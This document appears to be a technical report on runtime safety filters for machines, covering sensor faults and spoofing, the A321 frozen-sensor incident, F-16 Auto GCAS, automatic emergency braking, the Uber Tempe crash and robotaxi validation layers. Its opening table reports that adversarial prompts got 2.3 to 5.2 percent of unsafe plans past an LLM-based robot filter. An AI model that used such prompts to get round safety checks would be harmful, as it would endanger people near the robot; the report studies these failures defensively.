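| Filter | What the proof covers | What only tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | The output obeys the generated rules | Whether the rules are right: 2.3 to 5.2 percent of unsafe plans got through with adversarial prompts |
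| GARV (Das and colleagues) | A certified plan obeys the rule on every route in the contract | Whether the map and contract match the robot: no physical trials |
| Semantic filter (Brunke and colleagues) | The robot's hand stays outside the forbidden shapes | Whether the shapes are the right ones: 99 percent of the necessary constraints found, 60 percent of those generated correct |
| Contextual Safety Filtering (Yang and colleagues) | Each exact correction preserves or improves the margin between two reference movements | Whether the margin prevents harm: 80 to 90 percent fewer danger events |
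| Language-conditioned latent filter (Tabbara and colleagues) | Nothing | Everything: forbidden collisions fell from 76 to 46 percent when moving a block |

This difference affects what engineers have to retest when they replace a part of the system. RoboGuard's theorem holds for any planner, and a new planner doesn't change how the rule-writing model works. The theorem also holds if engineers replace the rule-writing model, but they have to measure the failure rate again because the new model may overlook different hazards. Contextual Safety Filtering needs new tests even when only the planner changes, because its reference movements come from the motion generator itself, so the same written rule produces a different margin for each generator.

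## What happens when the sensor data are wrong, late or falsified?

A safety filter that computes correctly can still let a machine crash if its estimate of the machine's state is wrong. The safety filter theorem holds only if the true state is among those the filter treats as possible, and a faulty sensor can cause the filter to exclude it.

Suppose the braking vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, 13 metres from an obstacle, and its distance sensor reads 1.5 metres too much. The planner asks to hold speed. The filter calculates that 13.5 metres would remain after the next 0.1 seconds, more than the 12.5 needed to stop, so it accepts. In fact only 12 would remain. The filter accepts the same request once more, then orders full braking with 11 metres left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.5 metres per second.

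If the distance reading is too high by e metres and everything else is exact, the impact speed can reach √(2be), where b is the braking limit. An error of half a metre can therefore cause a collision at 2 metres per second, however much faster the vehicle was travelling when it started to brake.

A reading that is too low has the opposite effect. If the vehicle is 14.5 metres away and the sensor reads 13, the filter rejects a request to hold speed, even though holding speed would have been safe. This delays a road vehicle slightly, but in an aircraft the intervention itself can be dangerous.

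### Frozen sensors on an Airbus A321

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The aircraft had a protection against stalling, which happens when the angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) becomes too large. This protection works as a safety filter, with the pilot as the planner. When the measured angle exceeds a threshold, the flight computers limit the angle the pilot can demand and lower the nose if the pilot releases the stick. The threshold falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) increases.

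The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at roughly 4.5 degrees about eight minutes after take-off. This had no effect at first because the protection's threshold was higher, but the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees as the Mach number rose. The crew noticed an odd speed display, and the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. While the autopilot was on, the protection would have taken effect only once the measured angle was a full degree above the threshold. Disengaging it removed that margin, so the protection took effect at once and lowered the nose.

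The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below the original height. The crew then had to keep pulling for almost an hour to hold that height.

To catch faulty sensors, the flight computers rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from the mean of all three, but this check rejected the one that still worked. Suppose the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the true angle was 1.5. The mean would be 3.5, so the correct reading would be 2 degrees from the mean and each frozen one only 1. Whenever two sensors agree on a wrong value, the correct sensor is twice as far from the mean as they are, so it fails the check first.

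A fault message also named the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested turning off the unit that processed its data. This changed nothing because the computers had already excluded that sensor's data. The technicians then worked out from the transmitted values that the other two sensors might have frozen. When the crew turned off the unit for one of them, the computers switched to a mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

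A month later, Airbus told crews to turn off two of the three units if this happened again, and warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. The European Aviation Safety Agency made the procedure mandatory. The BFU found no defect in the sensors that would explain the blockage. The procedure relies on a crew who can recognise a false intervention and fly without the protection, which most robots don't have.

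### Margins for measurement error

If the measurement error has a known limit, the filter can reserve extra room for it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added such a margin to the barrier condition. Their method splits the rate at which h changes into two parts, ḣ = p(x) + q(x)·u, so that p describes the machine's motion without a command and q the command's influence. If x̂ is the estimated state and its error is at most ε, the command must satisfy

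p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε·(L_p + L_α + L_q·‖u‖) ≥ −α·h(x̂)

The constants L_p, L_α and L_q limit how quickly p, α·h and q can change as the state changes. The required margin grows with the size of the command, because the strength of the command's effect is also uncertain.

For the braking vehicle, suppose the speed reading is exact and only the distance is uncertain. Neither p nor q depends on the distance, so L_p and L_q are zero. L_α equals the decay rate of 5 per second, and the limit on acceleration becomes

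a ≤ b(5(h − ε)/v − 1)

With an estimated 14 metres to the obstacle and an error of up to half a metre, the vehicle must brake at 2 metres per second squared instead of 1. Full braking starts at an estimated 13 metres instead of 12.5. If the sensor reads half a metre too low, the true distance at that point is 13.5 metres, so the filter may intervene up to a metre early. The range of false rejections can therefore be twice as wide as the error bound.

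The same error in measured speed requires a larger safety margin when the vehicle is moving faster. If the speed reading may be half a metre per second too low, the filter has to reserve an extra 1.3 metres at 10 metres per second and an extra 2.5 metres at 20 metres per second.

A large error can leave the filter with no acceptable command. Dean and colleagues prove that one always exists if the error at every state in the safe set stays below

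max { ‖q(x)‖/(2L_q), (p(x) + α·h(x))/(2(L_p + L_α)) }

The first term is large where the command affects safety strongly and predictably, and the second is large where the machine would remain safe without a command. The theorem assumes commands of unlimited size, so real brakes may still be too weak. Practical versions, like some predictive filters, can relax the condition at a penalty, but this gives up the guarantee.

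In a simulation, the filter had to keep a Segway's pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When the pitch reading had a constant error, the ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a program trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a camera. The largest estimation error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 it allowed for, so the theorem does not fully cover this success. The team also estimated the constants from sample points instead of proving them.

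### Checking every possible state

When sensor data fit two distant states, a filter can keep both as possibilities and accept any command that is safe in both. Suppose a delivery robot's sensor data match two identical corridors 30 metres apart. A margin around one estimated position would have to extend 30 metres to cover both positions, which would forbid almost every movement.

This reduces false rejections but does not eliminate them. If one corridor has a staircase 2 metres ahead, the robot has to stop there in both. It needs new information before it can continue, and it can sometimes get this by moving. Gao and colleagues give the example of a small push that reveals how an object responds to force. The filter still has to check that the exploratory movement is safe in every possible state.

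### Objects hidden from view

A sensor may measure everything in its view accurately and still miss a person behind a parked van. Treating unseen space as occupied is enough to avoid hitting hidden objects that stand still, but a moving object can come out and reduce the free distance while the vehicle brakes.

Suppose an object just out of sight could approach at up to w metres per second until the vehicle has stopped. If the visible distance is R, the vehicle's speed v must satisfy

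v²/(2b) + w·v/b ≤ R

The first term is the stopping distance, and the second is how far the object could travel during the stop. The table gives the highest speed for the braking vehicle when its sensors cover 20 metres of road.

| Hidden object the filter allows for | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 12.6 m/s |
| Person walking at 1.6 m/s | 11.1 m/s |
| Cyclist at 5 m/s | 8.6 m/s |
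| Car at 10 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

A filter that assumes an oncoming car may be hidden therefore halves the vehicle's speed at every such blind spot, although most of them hide nothing. If it assumes only pedestrians may be hidden, traffic flows better, but a cyclist may appear too late for the vehicle to avoid a collision. The designer has to decide which hidden objects are plausible at each place, so the map and traffic rules become part of the safety argument.

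A robot can also lose track of an object after its sensors have detected it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, describes a hypothetical robot whose internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. A robot arm can also create the problem, as Gao and colleagues note, because reaching for an object may hide it from the camera.

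When a person disappears from view, a filter can keep their last known position and enlarge the area around it. A person who walks behind a shelf could be anywhere within 4.8 metres after three seconds. If they stay hidden, the area grows to fill all the unseen space they could have reached, so the robot may keep waiting long after they have left.

### Late data and stuck readings

Cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors deliver data at different rates and with different delays. A filter therefore needs the time each measurement was taken, which may be well before the data arrived.

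Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second and a measurement placed a person 20 metres ahead, who may be walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the vehicle holds its speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes, the gap between them will shrink by 17.66 metres before the vehicle stops. The gap can therefore have shrunk by at most 2.34 metres since the measurement. Because it closes at up to 11.6 metres per second, the filter can accept the request only if the measurement is at most 0.2 seconds old.

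A camera that takes 15 images a second and needs 0.04 seconds to process each one delivers data up to 0.11 seconds old in normal operation. If one image is lost, the age can reach 0.17 seconds, which is still acceptable. If two are lost, it can reach 0.24 seconds and the vehicle must brake. At 19 metres the age limit falls to 0.12 seconds, so one lost image can trigger braking. Most of these interventions would be false rejections, because the person will usually not have walked towards the vehicle while the images were missing.

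A limit on the age of readings would not have detected the A321's frozen sensors, because their readings kept arriving on time. A separate check can look for values that stay constant while other measurements show that the machine is moving or turning. But a correct reading can also stay constant during smooth, steady motion, so a strict check would reject good sensors. Several sources gave the BFU analyses of how often single sensors had stuck on past flights, but the sources used different methods, and the investigators did not fully know what those methods were.

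### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned perception program can give a precise but wrong estimate for a scene unlike any in its training data. The error bound ε then has no clear basis. Dean and colleagues point out that analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error, while a safety guarantee needs a limit on the error at every state.

They use a simple model of how this limit depends on the training data:

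error ≤ Lγ + σ/√N

N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state. The first term allows for differences between those states, and the second for noise in the examples. If Lγ is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 0.15 with 25 nearby examples and 0.30 with 4. With none, there is no limit. Dean and colleagues use the model to decide where to collect more data. A filter could also use it during operation, widening its margin where examples are few and switching to the fallback where there are none.

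Such a check would also stop the machine in harmless places missing from the training data. It would miss some changes too, because the model assumes that the image depends only on the machine's state. A familiar position at dusk could pass the check even if every training image came from midday. The Segway simulation used a fixed camera and light source, so it did not test for this problem.

Other detectors check directly for unfamiliar images, but even a good one can raise many false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 percent of these and 1 percent of ordinary images. At 15 images a second, it would raise about 540 false alarms an hour and about 5 correct ones, so the vehicle could hardly drive if the filter braked at each alarm.

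The filter could wait for three alarms in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 18 hours if errors on successive images were independent. But successive images are similar, so a harmless shadow that triggers one alarm may well trigger the next two. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.13 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 1.3 metres.

### Errors shared with the planner

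A filter is least useful when it makes the same mistake as the planner. If both rely on a camera that misses a grey barrier against a grey sky, the planner steers towards the barrier and the filter accepts the plan, because neither detects the barrier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A shared map can cause the same problem, since a person missing from the scene map would also be missing from RoboGuard's rules.

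Suppose the planner and the filter each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would miss only one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of each one's failures had a shared cause that made both miss the obstacle, both would miss about one in 10,000, or roughly a hundred times as many.

Wang and colleagues warn that learned models which combine prediction with choosing or evaluating actions can fail together because they share data and an internal representation of the scene. They add that a model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is independent enough of the system it evaluates. A separate safety network trained on the planner's representation may therefore miss whatever that representation leaves out.

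A filter that uses the same sensors as the planner can still protect against many planner errors, such as driving too fast towards an obstacle both have detected. It offers little protection against an obstacle that neither detects, so tests need to measure protection against planner errors and missed obstacles separately.

### Independent sensors and disagreement

More sensors help only if the designer has a good rule for combining their readings. Suppose each sensor misses an obstacle in 0.1 percent of cases and reports a nonexistent one in 1 percent, and all errors are independent.

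| Rule | Obstacles missed | Clear paths rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, stop if either detects an obstacle | 0.0001% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, stop only if both do | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, stop if at least two do | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer must choose between more false rejections and more false acceptances. A third sensor reduces both, but those figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. The A321 had three sensors with the same part number in the same icy air. The common cause was even clearer in an earlier case involving another Airbus, which crashed near Perpignan in 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two of its angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing and froze on a flight three days later, before the crash.

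Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure, but they disagree more often when all are working properly. A radar may receive a strong echo from a metal plate that a camera correctly shows to be flat on the road. Stopping whenever sensors disagree may suit a slow warehouse robot, but not a car on a motorway.

Extra sensors also add weight, use power, and require more computing and calibration. These demands matter most on small machines. For example, a drone used to test a filter against false data carried a second flight controller with its own satellite receiver and motion sensors, and its developers modified the landing gear to save weight.

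### What remains certain when some sensors are compromised

False measurements can make a filter accept unsafe commands. A defence that only looks for unusual values cannot guarantee safety, because a false value may look normal. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, therefore allow false data of any size or pattern. They assume only that at most s sensors are compromised and that the set of compromised sensors does not change. The method also covers ordinary sensor faults.

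Suppose the vehicle has two distance sensors, one of which may be compromised. They read 20 and 13 metres. Either could be correct, so the filter must accept only commands that are safe at both distances. At 10 metres per second, it rejects a request to hold speed because that might leave only 12 metres. If the true distance is 20 metres, this is a false rejection. A third sensor that also reads 20 would establish that distance as correct, because at least two of the three sensors must be correct. But if two of the three may be compromised, 13 metres remains possible and the filter still has to brake.

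Most sensors measure only part of the state, so the general method combines their recent readings:

1. It takes every group of sensors that would remain if s of them were ignored.
2. For each group, it looks for a state that would explain all the group's recent readings and the commands sent in that time.
3. It discards groups for which no such state exists, and calculates where the machine would be now for each of the others.
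4. It picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the barrier condition for every remaining state.

If F predicts the next state and γ is a constant between 0 and 1, the condition in the last step is

h(F(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) for every plausible state x

The guarantee depends on how much redundancy the sensors provide. The table assumes an exact model and readings without noise.

| Sensors that can be removed without losing the state | Plausible states | What the filter guarantees |
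|---|---|---|
| Any 2s | One, the true state | Safety, and an acceptable command always exists |
| Any s, but not any 2s | A finite number | Safety as long as one command is acceptable for all of them |
| Not even any s | Possibly infinitely many | Safety only if, in addition, the unresolved part of the state does not affect the safety limits |

In the middle case, there may be no safe action. Suppose a car is approaching the end of a road divider too fast to stop, and the sensor data are consistent with the car being slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the divider. Steering left would be safe from the first position but might hit the divider from the second, and the reverse is true of steering right. No filter can determine which direction is safe without more information.

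A filter can still guarantee some safety limits when a compromised sensor prevents it from guaranteeing others. Tan and colleagues consider a vehicle with two sensors for each position coordinate and two for each velocity. If one position sensor is compromised, the filter may be unable to identify which of the pair is correct. It can still determine the velocity, because the change in position gives a further check on the velocity sensors. The designer can therefore guarantee a speed limit in advance for any single compromised sensor, but not a position limit.

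In a simulation by Tan and colleagues, three of the eight sensors were compromised and the data fitted four different states. The filter kept the vehicle inside a square for all four, although it could not tell which was true. It had to examine 56 groups of five sensors. With 20 sensors, of which five might be compromised, it would have to examine 15,504 groups, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale to large systems.

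Real sensors are noisy, and most machines have more complicated dynamics. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to such machines. If each adequate group of uncompromised sensors locates the state within a ball of radius δ, and the state can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors, then every plausible state lies within 4δ of the true one. This limits how far false data can mislead the filter, but the filter needs a correspondingly larger margin.

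In a simulation, a wheeled vehicle with five sensors, two of them compromised, had to stay within a band 6 units wide. It left the band without the secure filter and stayed inside with it. Any three sensors were enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stood still or kept moving exactly along one of the two coordinate axes. Redundancy can therefore depend on how the machine moves, and a fallback that stops it may also remove information the filter needs.

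### The 2025 drone tests

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a quadrotor that had to stay inside a square 6 metres wide. Its planned route passed within 20 centimetres of the edges. The filter used a simplified model of the drone, received two feeds of position and velocity data, and added a margin for noise.

In each test, the drone first flew with an ordinary safety filter and correct data. The team then falsified one position reading, and finally switched on the secure filter. With three of the four kinds of false data, the drone left the square under the ordinary filter. The secure filter brought it back each time, and it resumed its route. In one test, it then stayed further from one edge than necessary because the filter had to allow for an incorrect position as well as the true one.

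The drone could lose any one of its position and velocity readings and still determine its state, but not any two. With one false reading, its guarantee therefore held only while some command was acceptable for all plausible states. When the filter found no such command, it told the drone to stop and hover.

The second data feed was an exact copy of the first, although the drone carried a separate set of sensors. Two real sensors would differ slightly even when both worked, so the filter would need a wider margin to avoid mistaking noise for false data. Because the feed was copied, the test also could not include a fault in one physical sensor or a common cause that affected both sets. Tan and colleagues plan further tests with independent position estimates and interference at the sensors.

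## How have such filters performed in service, and what do they cost?

Some runtime filters have worked for years in fighter aircraft and ordinary cars, a longer record than any laboratory test provides. Published records variously count ground collisions avoided, crashes per vehicle, or miles driven. Most measure the performance of the whole aircraft or car, so it can be hard to tell how much the filter contributed.

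### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which recovered the unconscious student pilot's F-16 in 2016, is a predictive filter with the pilot as the planner. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it combines GPS with a digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path meets the terrain, including a safety buffer, the system starts the recovery and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

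Hobbs and colleagues list the Auto GCAS designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode for low-level flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

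The rule against needless intervention is based on time available, which is how long a recovery can be delayed and still avoid a crash. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. From this, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An aircraft descending at 150 metres per second loses 225 metres in that time.

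Counts of rescues differ slightly. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, figures the head of the company's Israeli business repeated in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The AFRL and Lockheed Martin pages are undated, so the manufacturer's count may include a later rescue.

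Each rescue in the count rests on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Even in the easy cases, when the pilot is unconscious close to the ground, the pilot might have woken in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. The aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before he woke to repeated radio calls and flew home. If the aircraft had carried the system and fallen slightly further, the flight might have counted as a rescue.

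The totals also come without flight hours, the number of false recoveries, or the number of aircraft that hit the ground despite the system, so there is nothing to compare them with. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Sources disagree on their share of aircraft losses, which Lockheed Martin puts at 26 percent and AFRL at roughly half.

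According to Air Combat Command, a researcher named Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. The figure was a forecast he made to win approval for the system, not a measured saving.

Older aircraft can cost much more to equip. Taiwan's F-16s have analogue flight controls, and Auto GCAS needs digital ones, so engineers had to develop new flight-control computers and software and rewire the aircraft. The air force sought the system after a fatal crash in 2018 but still had not installed it when another F-16 crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. The defence minister then planned to start installation by the end of the year and finish by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system. He said Auto GCAS relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer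 had failed.

The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars has a much larger record, which includes a comparison group. The driver is the planner, and the filter brakes when it predicts a collision that the driver is not preventing. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, studied equipment data for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

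MITRE (2025) reports that vehicles with emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent for 2021–2023. For every 100 crashes expected without the system, 54 happened with the older versions and 48 with the newer ones, about a ninth fewer.

The benefit for people outside cars was much smaller. Vehicles whose systems could also brake for pedestrians had 9 percent fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists. One likely reason is that a pedestrian can enter the vehicle's path from the side, which leaves less time to brake than when a car is already ahead in the same lane.

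The 49 percent figure measures the effect of having the system on the car, not the filter's success rate. It includes drivers who turned the system off and cars traveling too fast for it to prevent a crash. WardsAuto notes that the researchers left it to later work to determine whether the systems had activated in the crashes.

Crash data also reveal little about false rejections, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road usually leaves no police report. Complaints and recalls can expose such a fault, but they don't show how often it happens per mile. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also gives only the crash reductions in its summary. The study is therefore strong evidence of a benefit, but it can't show how many needless interventions drivers experienced.

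### Braking held back in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how a rule against false alarms can delay a necessary intervention. A Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The sequence below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
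|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.5 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | It predicts a collision, and a one-second block on braking begins |
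| 0.2 | 41 | The block ends, an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber called the one-second block "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking at more than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

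After the block, the car would brake up to those limits only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The main safeguard was therefore the operator, who received no alert when the block began. She was looking down until about a second before the impact, and her phone was streaming a television show.

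The block's effect on the impact speed can be roughly estimated from the recorded speeds. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the block began. If the brakes had immediately slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39. But because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have fallen only to somewhere between 30 and 35 miles per hour. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate it could have stopped in 21 metres, but only if the brakes reached full force instantly, which real brakes cannot do.

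The earlier prediction errors mattered even more, and removing the block would not have corrected them. By the same arithmetic, the car could have stopped within Uber's limits until about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that time, the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane. It discarded the woman's previous positions each time her classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing.

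The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision-avoidance system that could have served as a separate filter, but it switched off automatically while Uber's software drove. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and let the car brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

### Choosing between missed dangers and false alarms

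Auto GCAS also waits to avoid needless interventions, but it checks that the recovery will still work after the wait. Uber's block began only when ordinary braking was no longer enough. Waiting for confirmation is safe only if the filter reserves enough distance for it, which at 43 miles per hour is 19 metres for each second of waiting.

A simple comparison of costs shows why different machines need different thresholds. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm an intervention would prevent, and C the cost of a needless intervention. Intervening is worthwhile if

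p·H > (1 − p)·C

If H is a thousand times C, the filter should intervene when p exceeds about 0.1 percent. If H is only ten times C, perhaps because sudden braking could cause a crash behind, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. A false alarm that keeps the doors open does little harm, because passengers can usually take the stairs, but a person the sensor misses may be injured.

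A filter that tolerates a small p to improve comfort may still be a good design, but it no longer has a worst-case guarantee.

False alarms are especially hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose a car faces one real emergency in 100,000 miles, averages 30 miles per hour and checks its path ten times a second. It makes 120 million checks between emergencies. If false alarms are to be no more frequent than real emergencies, at most one check in 120 million can produce one.

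People may also respond to false alarms by turning the filter off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. If dangers are equally common on all flights, a filter that catches 99 percent of them but is on for only half the flights catches 49.5 percent overall, far less than a filter that catches 90 percent and always stays on.

### Trajectory checks in driverless cars

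A driverless car has nobody on board to correct its planner, so its developers have a strong reason to check each trajectory. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative model. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which make trajectories easier to check than they would be with only a neural network's internal numbers.

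Waymo's validation layer may not be fully independent of the model it checks. Waymo says the part of the model that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the trajectory and the check. Waymo doesn't explain how the layer handles this, how often it rejects a trajectory or what the car does after a rejection.

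In *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026), Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox describes a more clearly separate layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to check the main system's planned trajectory and decide whether to intervene. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), adds that this collision-avoidance system runs in parallel with the main driving software. It processes raw sensor data with both interpretable geometric algorithms and deep learning, and must work within tight computing limits. Separate algorithms reduce the risk of shared errors, though both systems could still miss an object that the car's sensors don't detect.

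These descriptions come from the companies. Most of what outsiders can examine is the performance of the whole car. In *ML at Waymo*, Waymo's Paul Tsui (2026) reports more than 170 million driverless miles to December 2025. He says the cars had 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, in each of three categories: crashes that deploy an airbag, cause an injury, or cause a serious injury or death. Even if the comparison is fair, it doesn't isolate the effect of the validation layer. To do that, Waymo would have to show what would have happened if the car had followed each rejected trajectory.

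Zoox has driven far fewer miles. Its framework adds up the predicted risks from the driving software, the vehicle and fleet operations. The company checks the total against its target before each safety-relevant change to software, hardware or procedures, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that Zoox considers its 3 million miles enough for "quite a high confidence" in these predictions. Axios also notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

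For the rarest harms, 3 million miles is too little to test the predictions directly. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate is below about one death per million miles, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is far too high to show that the cars are safer than human drivers in this respect, so the claim depends on the analysis.

Recall filings give outsiders some evidence about failures. In a 2025 filing with NHTSA, Zoox reported that its cars, when travelling at more than 40 miles per hour, could wrongly predict that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would enter their lane. A car might then plan a path that left too little time to avoid a collision. An independent check should reject such a path, but the description of the defect doesn't mention the check.

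NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how, in rare cases, a stopped or very slow Zoox vehicle could move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, a hazard similar to the one in the Cruise crash. Zoox stated that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and notify remote staff. That system would not help someone who had fallen without being hit.

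Companies can also test rare emergencies deliberately. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes tests in which other road users create conflicts that require urgent evasive manoeuvres. According to the paper, the number of possible scenarios is potentially infinite, so even a large test set covers only some of them.

### NVIDIA Halos and Agility's Digit

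There is even less public evidence about filters in commercial humanoid robots. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes NVIDIA's hardware and software platform, on which robot makers can build safety functions. The platform's IGX Thor computer has a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the main processors. In one configuration, the software also runs the robot's AI and its safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in one is less likely to disrupt the other.

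Another part of the platform uses fixed cameras around a worksite, which could detect a worker hidden from the robot by a shelf. The cameras address a different problem from a computer crash, because even a perfectly reliable processor can't react to a person missing from its data.

Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into its own system for detecting people. NVIDIA doesn't describe that system as a check on the planner's output. Such a check would need to detect people, but it would also need to predict Digit's motion and have a safe fallback.

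All of this comes from company claims. NVIDIA cites 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, more than 22,000 safety monitors, and assessments by the inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. These figures describe effort and internal safeguards, but not how often a robot failed to detect a person or stopped without reason.

### Measured costs in experiments

Hobbs and colleagues suggest four ways to measure how much a filter interferes: how long its fallback is in control, how much it changes commands, whether it acts only near the safety limit, and how large its safe set is. In several of the experiments described earlier, a check took 0.7 to 3 milliseconds, so checking can be fast once the filter has a model and a description of the scene. These times exclude most of the sensing work, which an independent filter may have to repeat.

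How much the filters interfered with the task varied far more. RoboGuard's robot completed every safe task, whereas the camera-based filter of Tabbara and colleagues stopped a robot arm from finishing 60 percent of its block-moving runs. The filter of Sahin and colleagues changed a driver's commands 84 percent of the time, but that driver was trying to leave the permitted corridor, so an ordinary driver would probably trigger far fewer interventions. A fair comparison between two filters therefore needs the same planner and tasks, because a low intervention rate may only mean that the planner was cautious.

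### What certification asks of a filter

Certifying a filter requires evidence about its parts and about how they work together. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which means checking whether it meets the users' needs. A correct proof that Auto GCAS always pulls up in time would help with verification, while pilots' ratings of its timing are part of validation.

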